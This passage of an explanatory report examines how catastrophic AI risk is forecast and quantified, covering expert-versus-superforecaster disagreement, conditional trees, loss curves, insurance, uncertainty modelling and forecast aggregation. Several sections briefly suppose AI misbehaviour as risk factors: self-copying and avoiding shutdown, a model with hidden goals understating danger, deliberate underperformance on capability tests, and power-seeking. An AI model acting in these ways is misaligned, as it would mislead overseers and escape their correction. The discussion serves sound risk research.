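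Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants then looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds, and concentrated on ones that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations, while its absence after years of progress would reassure the concerned group. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer should on average reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

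The groups also cared about different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about research into making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, while the sceptics' best questions were about deadly technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects, which come up often in public debate, would have changed few minds in either group.

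Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

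The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years are much closer. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. This category includes extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. Some of the agreement comes from this wider range of outcomes, so it doesn't mean the sceptics expect the same catastrophe at a later date.

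The Institute traces much of the remaining disagreement to general views about how the world works. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species, such as humans, drove less intelligent ones to extinction. In effect, the groups had chosen different reference classes, as one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Neither group was persuaded to switch during eight weeks of discussion.

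If so, asking which events would change people's minds may not be the best way to compare their views. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests taking the structure of another person's model and filling in one's own probabilities. A sceptic could do this with Carlsmith's six premises and see which probabilities differ from his, although a sceptic who thinks the whole argument is structured wrongly would still object.

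The project was small, and it can't separate the effect of a person's opinion from that of their training, because almost all the sceptics were superforecasters and all the concerned participants were experts. It would be worth asking the same 22 people again after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, since the sceptics had said that real demonstrations would change their views.

### Conditional trees

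The Institute used a related method, the conditional tree, to look for early signs of danger. A conditional tree links a final outcome to earlier events that would make it more or less likely. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would substantially change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers used the answers to write 75 questions with exact rules for deciding the outcome. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or didn't happen.

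These answers give each question a "value of information", which measures how much the forecaster expects to learn from it. Consider an example from the adversarial collaboration. Someone who puts the risk at 25% thinks there is a 20% chance of a certain piece of good news by 2030. If it comes, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The two possibilities must average out to her present view:

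0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

A forecaster can estimate a risk on the assumption that some earlier event happens, and again on the assumption that it doesn't. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the two estimates should average to her current one. If they didn't, she would already have a reason to change it. The event's value as an indicator depends on how far apart the two estimates are and how likely each outcome is. An event that would greatly change her estimate but will almost certainly not happen is of little use.

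McCaslin and colleagues report each question's value as a percentage of what the forecaster would gain from knowing for certain whether AI will cause extinction. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and people failing to respond effectively, scored 6.3%. The score was 3.6% for a question about whether AI systems would take away a large group's basic rights by 2030, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens out of a national election. A question about developers having to spend more than $5 million to disable a power-seeking AI scored 1.6%.

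The comparison set was ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites, the best of which scored only 0.28%. Among questions that resolve in 2030, the new questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Popular questions tend to be about how fast AI is advancing, which may interest people even if they don't expect the answer to tell them much about extinction.

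The exact scores are uncertain because only eight superforecasters answered most questions. The superforecasters were also fairly sceptical, and experts valued somewhat different questions, giving more weight to whether developers had succeeded in giving AI the intended goals. Still, the scores are low enough that a single decisive sign is unlikely. From the answer to the best question, a superforecaster would learn about one-sixteenth of what there is to know about the outcome.

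A good indicator should also help outsiders decide which side to trust, which requires the two sides to expect different results. Morris notes that people in the tournament who disagreed strongly about extinction often agreed about the short-run questions. Suppose concerned forecasters give an event a 40% chance of happening by 2030 and sceptics give it 35%. If the event happened, someone who had found the two groups equally credible would be only 53% confident in the concerned group.

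### Can AI models do better?

In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute sees this as some reason to believe that AI forecasting may now be state of the art. The result is good evidence of how well AI forecasts on questions that organisers can score.

Forecasting rare catastrophes requires different skills from forecasting short-run questions. In the 2022 tournament, a program that always predicted no change did at least as well as the individual forecasters, but it would give human extinction a probability of zero. Its good record is no reason to believe that zero. AI models are much more capable than this program, but part of their success on short-run questions could also come from looking up how often something has happened and extending a trend. Those methods help least when an event has never happened. If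 people's accuracy on short-run questions was no guide to their long-run estimates, there is no obvious reason to assume that it would be for AI models.

Asking AI to estimate the risk from AI is also somewhat circular. Besides repeating figures from human surveys, models may learn from earlier AI-generated forecasts reported in the news, and a number could become more widely repeated without any new evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about human forecasters, who may start from the tournament's published medians and adjust them only slightly.

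A more serious difficulty is that the estimates become least trustworthy in the worlds where the danger is greatest. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has hidden goals that would lead it to play down the danger, in which case it would certainly give a low estimate. Suppose also that a model without such goals would give a low estimate 80% of the time. After hearing a low estimate, the chance that the model has hidden goals is

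0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 0.12, or 12%

The reassuring answer has made the worrying possibility slightly more likely. These numbers are invented, and the example isn't evidence that current models behave this way. Using models from several developers gives some protection, unless the models share the same faults. But AIRO's first four models came from only two companies.

### Checking an estimate without waiting for the outcome

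Researchers can still test an estimate in several ways, and the easiest is to check whether it contradicts itself. For example, the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI can't exceed the chance of one from any cause. AIRO's forecasts pass this test. On the same day in September 2026, the models put the chance of any catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity at 0.04% within a year, 1.1% by the end of 2030, 8.5% by 2050 and 19% by 2100, and each figure is higher than the one for AI alone.

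Subtracting the AI figures leaves a risk from all other causes of about 0.03% in the first year and 0.63% by the end of 2030. That implies about 0.18% a year over the remaining three years and four months, six times the first year's risk. There is no obvious reason for the danger from nuclear war or natural pandemics to jump that much. The jump suggests that the models may not be treating short and long periods consistently, which people also find hard. It doesn't prove an error, because AI might increase some of these other risks and subtracting one median from another is only approximate. The Institute could test for inconsistency by asking each model for a separate probability for every year.

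Morris describes plans to give human forecasters similar tests. Researchers would check whether forecasters contradict themselves when comparing very small probabilities, and ask them whether a risk is larger or smaller than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. They would also test forecasters on simulated worlds. Because the researchers built the simulation, they know the true probability of a rare event in it and don't need data from real catastrophes, which are scarce. Such a test can show whether someone tends to say 1% when the answer is 0.001%, but not whether they understand how the real world works.

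Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts, worked about as well as ordinary scoring in a few real cases, including forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. The method assumes that the best way to predict what other careful people will say is to work out the truth. If there is little evidence, guessing the usual answer may work better, and the forecasts could then agree closely without being accurate.

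Backtesting means giving a model only the information available at some earlier date and comparing its predictions with what happened next. For example, a cybercrime model built on data up to 2023 could predict losses in 2024 and 2025. When an AI model makes the forecasts, the test questions have to be about events after its training data ends, since otherwise that data may contain the answers.

Researchers can backtest only parts of most catastrophe models. The tournament's AI questions served as a backtest of one part, the speed of AI progress, and most participants did badly. Nobody can backtest the step from a powerful AI to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Suppose the early steps of a model have passed every test and together have a probability of 40%, while the probability of the last step could be anywhere from 1% to 50%. The overall probability is then between 0.4% and 20%,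 and more testing of the early steps won't narrow that range much.

The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The results will show whether people who forecast well over eight years have different views about long-run risk from those who forecast badly. McCaslin and colleagues also want to find out whether forecasters revise their estimates of extinction as they said they would. If a forecaster said a certain event would make her much more worried, but she barely changes her estimate when it happens, then the estimate depended on something she hadn't stated.

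## How are the severity of harm and the worst outcomes estimated?

Most of the forecasts described so far give the chance that harm will pass one fixed threshold, but not how far past it the harm might go. This matters because a disaster that kills 2 million people calls for very different preparations from one that kills 800 million. To estimate severity, analysts must choose a unit of harm and work out how likely each amount is.

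### Deaths, dollars and the rate between them

Analysts mostly measure harm in deaths or money, because both are countable. Murray and colleagues chose the unit to suit the type of risk, and used dollars for cyberattacks. They don't claim their method works for diffuse harms that build up across a society, such as disruption of the labour market.

Many disasters cause both deaths and financial losses, so comparing their severity requires putting a dollar value on a death. The MIT Delphi study uses $100,000. AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard of AI forecasts, uses $2.2 million, and its severity levels also count illness and injury.

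The dollar value assigned to each death can decide which disaster counts as worse. Suppose an epidemic kills 20,000 people and costs $50 billion, while a cyberattack kills nobody and costs $90 billion. At $2.2 million per death, the epidemic's total is $94 billion, slightly worse than the cyberattack. At $100,000 per death, the epidemic's total is $52 billion, and the cyberattack is much worse.

Economists often derive such rates from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $22 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $2.2 million to prevent one expected death. The resulting rate is reasonable for road safety, where the rest of society carries on as before. It is a poor guide to a disaster that kills a tenth of the population, because hospitals, food supplies and governments might fail too, and the rate leaves out those losses.

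Lost political freedom is even harder to convert into money. It has no market price, people disagree about its value, and the loss depends heavily on whether a regime lasts ten years or forever. AIRO forecasts human disempowerment separately instead of pricing it, which avoids an arbitrary conversion rate but leaves no single total to compare.

An analyst can still show what value judgement a choice implies and leave readers to make it. Suppose a policy would prevent 10,000 expected deaths but add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a lasting dictatorship. Dividing 10,000 by 0.001 gives 10 million, so the policy is worthwhile only if the dictatorship would be less bad than 10 million deaths.

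### Exceedance curves

After choosing a unit, an analyst can describe severity with a loss distribution, which gives the probability of each size of loss. Insurers often plot it as an exceedance curve, which shows the chance of a loss greater than each amount. Kaplan and Garrick call this a risk curve.

A yearly curve combines how often events happen with how large they are. If there are on average λ events a year, and each has a probability S(x) of causing a loss above *x*, there will be on average λ × S(x) such losses a year. If the events are independent and arrive at a constant rate, the chance of at least one is

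1 − e^(−λ × S(x))

For example, if there are two events a year and each has a 1% chance of causing a loss above $10 billion, the chance of at least one loss that large is about 2% a year.

Some curves describe the largest single loss in a year, and others describe the year's total. For example, a 5% chance of more than $2 billion in total damage this year would be one point on a curve of yearly totals. Ten separate losses of $12 billion would take the total past $100 billion, even though no single loss was near that amount. AIRO uses both approaches. Its headline question is about one catastrophe, while its questions about cyberattacks, epidemics and misaligned AI are about cumulative harm.

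### Why the tail matters

Two curves can have the same average and disagree completely about extreme losses. Suppose the average loss per event is $1 billion. Under an exponential distribution, with *x* in billions of dollars, the chance of a loss above *x* is

P(loss > x) = e^(−x)

Under a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5 and a smallest possible loss of *k*, it is

P(loss > x) = (k / x)^1.5

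The average of this Pareto distribution is 3*k*, so *k* must be one-third of a billion dollars. The chance of a loss above $100 billion is then (1/300)^1.5, or about 1 in 5,200.

| Loss from one event | Exponential | Pareto, exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $1 billion | 37% | 19% |
| Above $10 billion | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 160 |
| Above $100 billion | 4 in 10⁴⁴ | 1 in 5,200 |
| Above $1 trillion | 5 in 10⁴³⁵ | 1 in 164,000 |

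Under the exponential curve, every extra $1 billion in the size of a loss cuts the chance of exceeding it by 63%. Under the Pareto curve, the loss has to grow tenfold for that chance to fall by a factor of about 32. The Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme losses are common enough to make up a large part of the average loss, or even most of it. Only 1 event in 160 exceeds $10 billion under the Pareto curve, but those events account for 18% of expected losses, compared with about 0.05% under the exponential curve.

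A heavy tail also makes past averages misleading. With an exponent of 1.5, the variance is infinite, and even in a large sample the average loss is below the true average about two times in three. It rises to the true average only when a huge loss occurs. With an exponent of 1 or less, the true average is infinite too.

An analyst could probably tell these two exact curves apart with a few dozen losses, because 28% of exponential losses are below $333 million and no Pareto losses are. But real losses may follow one pattern at ordinary sizes and another at extreme ones, so an analyst can't infer the shape of the tail from small losses. Under the Pareto curve, it would take about 490 events to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss above $10 billion. At five events a year, that would take almost a century, and AI systems and the defences against them would change many times in that period.

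The exponent also affects the estimated chance of extreme losses. If the average stays at $1 billion but the exponent is 3, the chance of a loss above $100 billion falls from 1 in 5,200 to about 1 in 3.4 million. For AI catastrophes, analysts have to choose the exponent mostly by judgement or borrow it from another kind of disaster.

### Dark speculation

If past losses can't show what the tail looks like, analysts can try to imagine the events in it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and another estimate their probability and cost, as an insurance underwriter would. This approach is meant to avoid what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event so far is the worst possible.

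Their template is an exercise in which the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary terrorist attack. In one version, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The instructions specify the street corner, the time, the amount of explosive, the wind and the area of contamination. An insurer can look up which of its customers are in that area and calculate what it would owe them for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

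A story about AI would have a similar level of detail. Carpenter and colleagues sketch one in which a terrorist uses an AI system to help obtain a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway, where 5,000 people ride in the contaminated cars. They want each story to set out the human and machine actors, what each does, and at least one point where a different action would have prevented the disaster. The procedure then runs in rounds:

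1. An agency writes a story and sends it to the underwriters.
2. The underwriters estimate how likely the event is over a given period, and how large the losses would be if it happened.
3. They also update their estimates for similar events that have really occurred.
4. The agency combines the imagined and observed risks into a new total and publishes it with the story.
5. The agency writes another story.

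**The model.** Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those "God alone knows". Each round is supposed to move an event from the last group into the imagined group. They describe the losses as a compound Poisson process, in which events arrive at random at a constant average rate and each causes a loss of random size. If λ is the average number of events a year, ξ the average loss and σ² the variance of a loss, then

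expected yearly loss = λξ

variance of yearly loss = λ(σ² + ξ²)

They compare an analyst who follows the procedure with one who doesn't but who still notices each imagined risk with probability π. The second analyst's estimate is lower on average by (1 − π)λξ, where λ is the expected number of events per year and ξ is the average loss per event. For example, an event that the underwriters expect once in 50 years, with an average loss of $50 billion, adds $1 billion a year to the total. An analyst with a 30% chance of thinking of it would leave out $700 million of that on average. She would also underestimate how much losses vary. The gap is largest at the beginning and shrinks if she becomes better at noticing risks on her own.

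The model also includes a rule for when to stop writing stories. The agency should write another story as long as its expected benefits, including better estimates and new ideas for prevention, exceed the cost of writing and assessing it.

These results compare one analyst with the other, not with the truth. The model assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. If they don't, the procedure can make an estimate worse. Suppose a scenario's true expected loss is $1 billion a year but the underwriters put it at $3 billion. Using their figure gives an error of $2 billion, while ignoring the scenario gives an error of $1 billion.

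Carpenter and colleagues consider this danger and argue that separating the two groups helps, because underwriters who didn't write a frightening story are free to call it very unlikely. In their model, this works if the underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined disaster grows. But the errors seem at least as likely to grow, since underwriters have the least experience with the largest disasters. The Atlanta exercise doesn't resolve this, because insurers in it mainly estimate the size of the loss. Estimating what a described explosion would cost is much easier than estimating how likely it is.

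Another weakness is that the proofs rely on a moment-generating function, which doesn't exist when losses follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. With an exponent of 1.5, the average loss is finite but the variance is infinite, so the result about averages can still hold but the result about variance can't. Carpenter and colleagues cite research on similar processes with extreme losses, so a version that handles them may be possible.

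They acknowledge that real catastrophes may also come in clusters, for instance after attackers discover a new technique, and that damage to a power grid can spread to transport and finance. A misaligned AI might prefer actions that people haven't imagined, which would be a reason to keep some stories secret. They report no trial of the procedure with real underwriters, and say that trying it is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

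### How insurers treat AI catastrophes

Insurers have practical experience with rare, expensive events, but AI doesn't fit their usual methods well. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes how the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, tested generative AI in October 2025 against nine standard criteria for whether private companies can insure a risk. Generative AI failed three and had significant problems with five more. CSIS says two of the failures are that the maximum possible loss is too large and that insurers can't see how their customers use AI. It gives the third as the frequency of losses in one place and their average size in another.

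The maximum loss is a problem for insurers because many companies rely on the same few AI models. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million this year. If the losses are independent, the total will almost certainly be between $70 million and $130 million, and the insurer can set a premium to cover it. If instead all the losses would come from one faulty model, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of $10 billion in claims. The expected loss is $100 million in both cases, but the second case could bankrupt the insurer.

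Many American insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy language, offered forms from January 2026 that exclude claims arising from generative AI, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that have applied to use AI exclusions, and cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation of AI use alone might remove cover.

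Insurers that have permission to exclude AI risks may not use it. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to apply its own exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that nobody may know how widely insurers are using AI exclusions until customers renew their policies. An exclusion also doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. An insurer might exclude a risk because it can't tell whether the yearly chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and the right premium would be 100 times as high in the first case.

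Some companies sell AI insurance, but with low limits. Specialist policies generally pay at most $25 million to $50 million, according to CSIS, and OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million in 2025. An insurer that will pay no more than $50 million doesn't need to know whether the customer's loss would be $1 billion or $100 billion, so the prices of these policies are little help in estimating the worst outcomes.

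**Modelled scenarios.** Insurers need scenarios to estimate how much they could lose on many policies at once. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, written by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum for the cyber risk modelling company CyberCube, sorts possible events into six families. One covers failures of an AI model on which many businesses depend, and another covers physical harm, including the misdirection of critical infrastructure and the design of biological agents. They point out that an outside scan can show that a company uses a particular AI model, but not what for. Without that information, an insurer can't tell whether a failure would interrupt a chatbot or a hospital's operations.

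The best-known dollar figure comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that AIUC described a severe event with about $100 billion in direct losses. AIUC also warned of wider costs in the trillions if insurers then withdrew cover and businesses used less AI. For comparison, the attacks of September 11, 2001 caused more than $40 billion in insured losses. AIUC gave no probability for its scenario, so the figure can't be placed on an exceedance curve. Critics also note that the company benefits if more businesses buy AI insurance.

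**State backing.** AIUC's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that catastrophes such as biological attacks, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control need special arrangements. It suggests government support, a fund owned jointly by AI developers, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs. CSIS favours a structure like the one the United States created for nuclear power in 1957. A private insurer would pay the first part of a loss, the industry would share the next part, and the government would cover the rest.

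According to CSIS, AIUC has sketched a first layer of roughly $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If the pool held $30 billion, a $100 billion loss would leave the government with $69.5 billion. The government would therefore need an estimate of the largest losses, for which there is the least evidence. CSIS wants an incident database first, so that Congress doesn't commit money blindly. Fathom, a nonprofit, sponsored CSIS's research, and CSIS recommends Fathom's proposal for independent AI auditors. Two scholars of insurance law, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, are less worried and expect a private market to develop as it did for cyberattacks.

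### Why extinction doesn't fit a loss curve

An exceedance curve for deaths has to end at the number of people alive, about 8 billion. Suppose 1 in 1,000 events of some kind kills more than 10 million people, and the chance falls tenfold with each tenfold rise in the death toll. Extending this curve gives a 1 in 1 million chance of more than 10 billion deaths, which is impossible. Stopping the curve at 8 billion gives a 1 in 800,000 chance of extinction, but this treats extinction as a somewhat larger version of past disasters.

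That could be wrong in either direction. A pandemic that killed most people might never reach isolated communities, so the true chance of extinction could be much lower. An AI system that was able and determined to kill most of humanity might go on to kill the rest, so extinction could account for almost all the probability above some death toll. Data on smaller disasters can't show which of these is right.

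The number of deaths is also a poor measure of how bad extinction would be. By that measure, killing all 8 billion people is only about 1% worse than killing 7.9 billion. But 100 million survivors could have descendants and rebuild, which extinction would make impossible. How much this matters depends on how much one values people who don't yet exist.

Money is an even worse measure of how bad extinction would be. Compensation requires someone to receive it, and prices come from people who expect to go on buying and selling. An insurer that sold cover against extinction would never pay a claim, so it could profit at any premium, and the premium would not measure the harm.

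Giving extinction an infinite loss doesn't solve the problem, because a 1 in 10 chance and a 1 in 1 trillion chance would then have the same expected loss, and a single imagined scenario would outweigh every other risk and benefit. Carpenter and colleagues warn against making rules this way, and say that any exercise that includes the end of the world should also consider how people would probably respond.

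A permanent loss of human control might not appear on a curve of deaths, since it could happen without killing anyone. AIRO forecasts disempowerment separately, which at least keeps that outcome from being left out. An analyst can likewise report the probability of extinction next to the loss curve instead of trying to place it on the curve.

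## How is uncertainty represented and combined?

In a risk model, the value of an input may be unclear, two inputs may tend to be high together, experts may disagree, and the whole model may have the wrong form. Paté-Cornell described six levels of treating uncertainty in 1996, and Touzet and colleagues argue that high-stakes decisions about AI call for the upper levels. At level 0, the analyst only names the hazard. Level 1 adds a worst case, level 2 gives a plausible upper bound, and level 3 gives a single best estimate. Level 4 is a risk curve that mixes aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Level 5 is a family of curves, and the distance between them shows how far the experts or data sources disagree.

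### Ranges and distributions

Two experts may both say that a step in an attack succeeds 20% of the time, one after studying many cases and the other as a guess. Asking each for a range, as SaferAI does, shows how uncertain they are. The analyst then fits a probability distribution to each range, which spreads the expert's confidence over all the possible values.

For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use the Beta distribution. It covers only values between 0 and 1, so it can't produce an impossible probability, and it can lean towards either end. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape:

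density at p ∝ p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

mean = α / (α + β)

For a given mean, larger values of α and β make the distribution narrower. They work rather like a count of past successes and failures, which makes new data easy to add. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the distribution becomes Beta(α + s, β + f). Suppose both experts now learn of ten more attempts, of which five succeeded:

| Expert | Distribution before | Middle 90% of values | Mean before | Mean after |
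|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Beta(2, 8) | 4% to 43% | 20% | 35% |
| Well informed | Beta(20, 80) | 14% to 27% | 20% | 23% |

The same news moves the first expert a long way and the second only a little, although both started at 20%.

Costs and numbers of attackers have no natural upper limit. For these, Murray and colleagues use the PERT distribution, a stretched Beta distribution with a minimum *a*, a most likely value *m* and a maximum *b*. Its mean is

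(a + 4m + b) / 6

If an attack costs at least $0.2 million, most likely $0.5 million and at most $3 million, the mean loss is about $0.87 million. An analyst who used only the most likely value would underestimate it by more than 40%.

### Monte Carlo simulation

Multiplying several distributions together by hand is usually impractical, so analysts use a computer to draw random values from them. In SaferAI's cyber models, the procedure is roughly this:

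1. Pick one expert at random.
2. Draw one value for every factor from that expert's distributions.
3. Combine the values to get the yearly damage.
4. Repeat many times and sort the results.

One draw might give 20 groups of attackers, 50 attempts each, a 3% chance of success and $0.4 million of damage per success, for a total of $12 million. The next might give 30 groups, 80 attempts each, a 6% chance of success and $1 million per success, for a total of $144 million. After 10,000 draws, the 500th lowest result is the 5th percentile, and the share of results above $1 billion is the estimated chance that the damage exceeds that amount.

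More draws reduce the random error in the simulation, but they can't correct a badly chosen range. Rare outcomes need many draws. An outcome with a 1 in 100,000 chance per draw has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 10,000 draws, and an analyst could easily mistake its absence for evidence of safety.

Murray and colleagues asked their experts about average values, so the draws in their simulation reflect uncertainty about the averages but not variation from one year to the next. Suppose the average is known to be two successful attacks a year. A simulation of this kind gives two every time, but if the attacks are independent, about 14% of years will have none and about 5% will have five or more. A two-level simulation would draw the average in an outer loop and then simulate individual years in an inner one. Murray and colleagues left this out for simplicity. They acknowledge that their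 method probably underestimates the risk when losses have a heavy tail, and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

### When uncertain steps move together

Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and an analyst thinks each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average for each step is 50%. If the three uncertainties are independent, the average joint probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. But all three may depend on the same unknown fact, as in the earlier example of a careful or careless world. Then either every step is at 10% or every step is at 90%, and the average is

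(0.1³ + 0.9³) / 2 = 0.365, or 36.5%

| Joint probability of the three steps | Chance of this case if independent | Chance if they move together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 0.9% | 37.5% | 0 |
| 8.1% | 37.5% | 0 |
| 72.9% | 12.5% | 50% |
| **Average** | **12.5%** | **36.5%** |

The analyst's uncertainty about each step is the same in both columns, but the overall risk nearly triples. Correlation can also lower the estimate. If there were only two steps, and one was always at 10% when the other was at 90%, the joint probability would be 9%, compared with 25% if they were independent. This might happen if an obvious danger at one step prompted people to take more care at the next.

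Most current models of AI risk assume that their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection, so if one step of an attack proves easier than expected, the other is more likely to as well. The number of possible correlations grows quickly with the number of inputs, from 10 pairs for five inputs to 45 for ten, and an expert may have no good way to estimate any of them.

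The simplest remedy is to add the shared cause to the model. If an attacker's skill affects four steps, the analyst can draw the skill once and let all four depend on it. When nobody can identify the cause, the analyst can use a copula, a mathematical function that links several distributions without changing any of them individually. For example, each step's probability could still be 10% or 90% with equal chances, while the copula sets how often the high values occur together. Choosing a copula is difficult because two of them can give the same overall correlation but differ in how often extreme values coincide, which matters most for a catastrophe.

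Capability tests may understate what an AI system can do, either because testers fail to draw out all its abilities or because the system deliberately performs badly. This could affect every estimate that relies on such tests. Murray and colleagues expect that if analysts modelled this possibility explicitly, its probability would matter more than any other input, because understated capabilities would make all the scenarios look safer than they are.

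### Does uncertainty dissolve the risk?

In the independent column of the table, the average risk is 12.5%, but half of the cases have a risk below 1%. Froolow, a health economist, based an argument on this pattern in the essay *Dissolving AI Risk*. The essay is about the chance that an AI system escapes human control and permanently disempowers humanity, assuming that somebody builds artificial general intelligence.

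Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using questions adapted from Carlsmith's chain of premises. Froolow then simulated 5,000 chains, taking the answer to each question from a randomly chosen respondent. The average risk was still around 15%, because when answers are drawn independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. But about half of the chains gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave 50% or more. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

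The method comes from a paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain 10 billion civilisations or none besides ours. The average is 5 billion, but it is misleading if we want to know whether an empty sky should surprise us. It shouldn't, because there was a 50% chance of it.

Several readers replied that the comparison fails because Froolow's uncertain quantity is itself a probability. If a coin toss decides whether the risk of extinction is 3% or 33%, the chance of extinction is simply 18%. The published results even rule out 1.6% as the overall probability. In 7.6% of the simulated worlds, the risk was above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least

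0.076 × 0.35 ≈ 0.027, or 2.7%

The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, which gives very low forecasts much more influence than an ordinary average does.

Froolow answered that the spread matters for planning even if the average is right. If one house in five on a street has dangerous wiring and a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and the others have a 1% chance, a buyer who knows nothing else faces a risk of about 11%. But no house on the street has that risk, and the best response is to find out who did the wiring before paying for expensive insurance. This is a good reason to study which kind of world we live in, but not to act as though the risk were 1.6% before anyone has found out.

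The simulation also depends on treating the answers as independent. A respondent who is pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about the rest, and mixing answers from different people removes this correlation. If one person answers 10% to each of three questions and another answers 90% to each, mixing their answers gives an average risk of 12.5%, while drawing each chain from one person, as SaferAI does, gives 36.5%. Froolow acknowledged that the method is very sensitive to correlation. But when each chain comes from one person, half of the chains still have a risk of only 0.1%, so correlation weakens the claim about the average more than the claim that low-risk worlds are common.

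Another objection is that when the probabilities of steps that must all happen are multiplied, one low answer makes the result low, and no high answer can make up for it. Some answers may also be too low because of the multiple-stage fallacy. If the survey had instead asked about three things that must all go right for humanity to survive, with the same answers of 10% and 90%, half of the independent chains would give a chance of survival below 1%. The same method would then suggest that we probably live in a high-risk world. Froolow looked for other models but found only Carlsmith's estimates and those of ten reviewers who used the same chain.

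It is also unclear what a low-risk "world" is. If experts see a 75% chance that safety is hopeless, they may mean that safety depends on a fixed property of the technology that nobody has discovered yet. Or they may mean that it depends on whether careless developers get access to the technology, in which case people can still change the odds. The survey answers look the same either way, so their spread alone can't show whether efforts to reduce the risk would work.

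### Combining forecasts that disagree

Suppose four forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. An analyst who needs a single figure could take the mean, the median or the geometric mean of odds. For the last, the analyst converts each probability *p* to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the four odds, takes the fourth root, and converts the result back to a probability.

| Rule | Result | If the lowest forecast were 0.001% | If the highest forecast were 90% |
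|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.3% | 15.3% | 25.3% |
| Median | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.2% | 1.0% | 5.3% |

The **mean** is exactly the probability of the catastrophe if one of the four forecasters is right and each is equally likely to be the one. It also stays consistent when the analyst divides a risk into parts. But the highest forecast dominates it. The 50% forecast alone makes the mean at least 12.5%, however low the others are, while a hundredfold change in the lowest forecast barely changes it.

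One careless or exaggerated answer has little effect on the median, which is why Murray and colleagues use it when they show experts the first round of answers. But the median also ignores what the people at the extremes know. If the forecaster at 50% raised her estimate to 90% after seeing secret test results, the median would not change.

The **geometric mean of odds** treats the difference between 0.1% and 1% as seriously as the difference between 1% and 10%, which seems right when forecasters disagree by powers of ten. It also handles shared evidence well. If all four forecasters learn something that doubles their odds, the combined odds also double, while the odds implied by the arithmetic mean rise by only about 54%.

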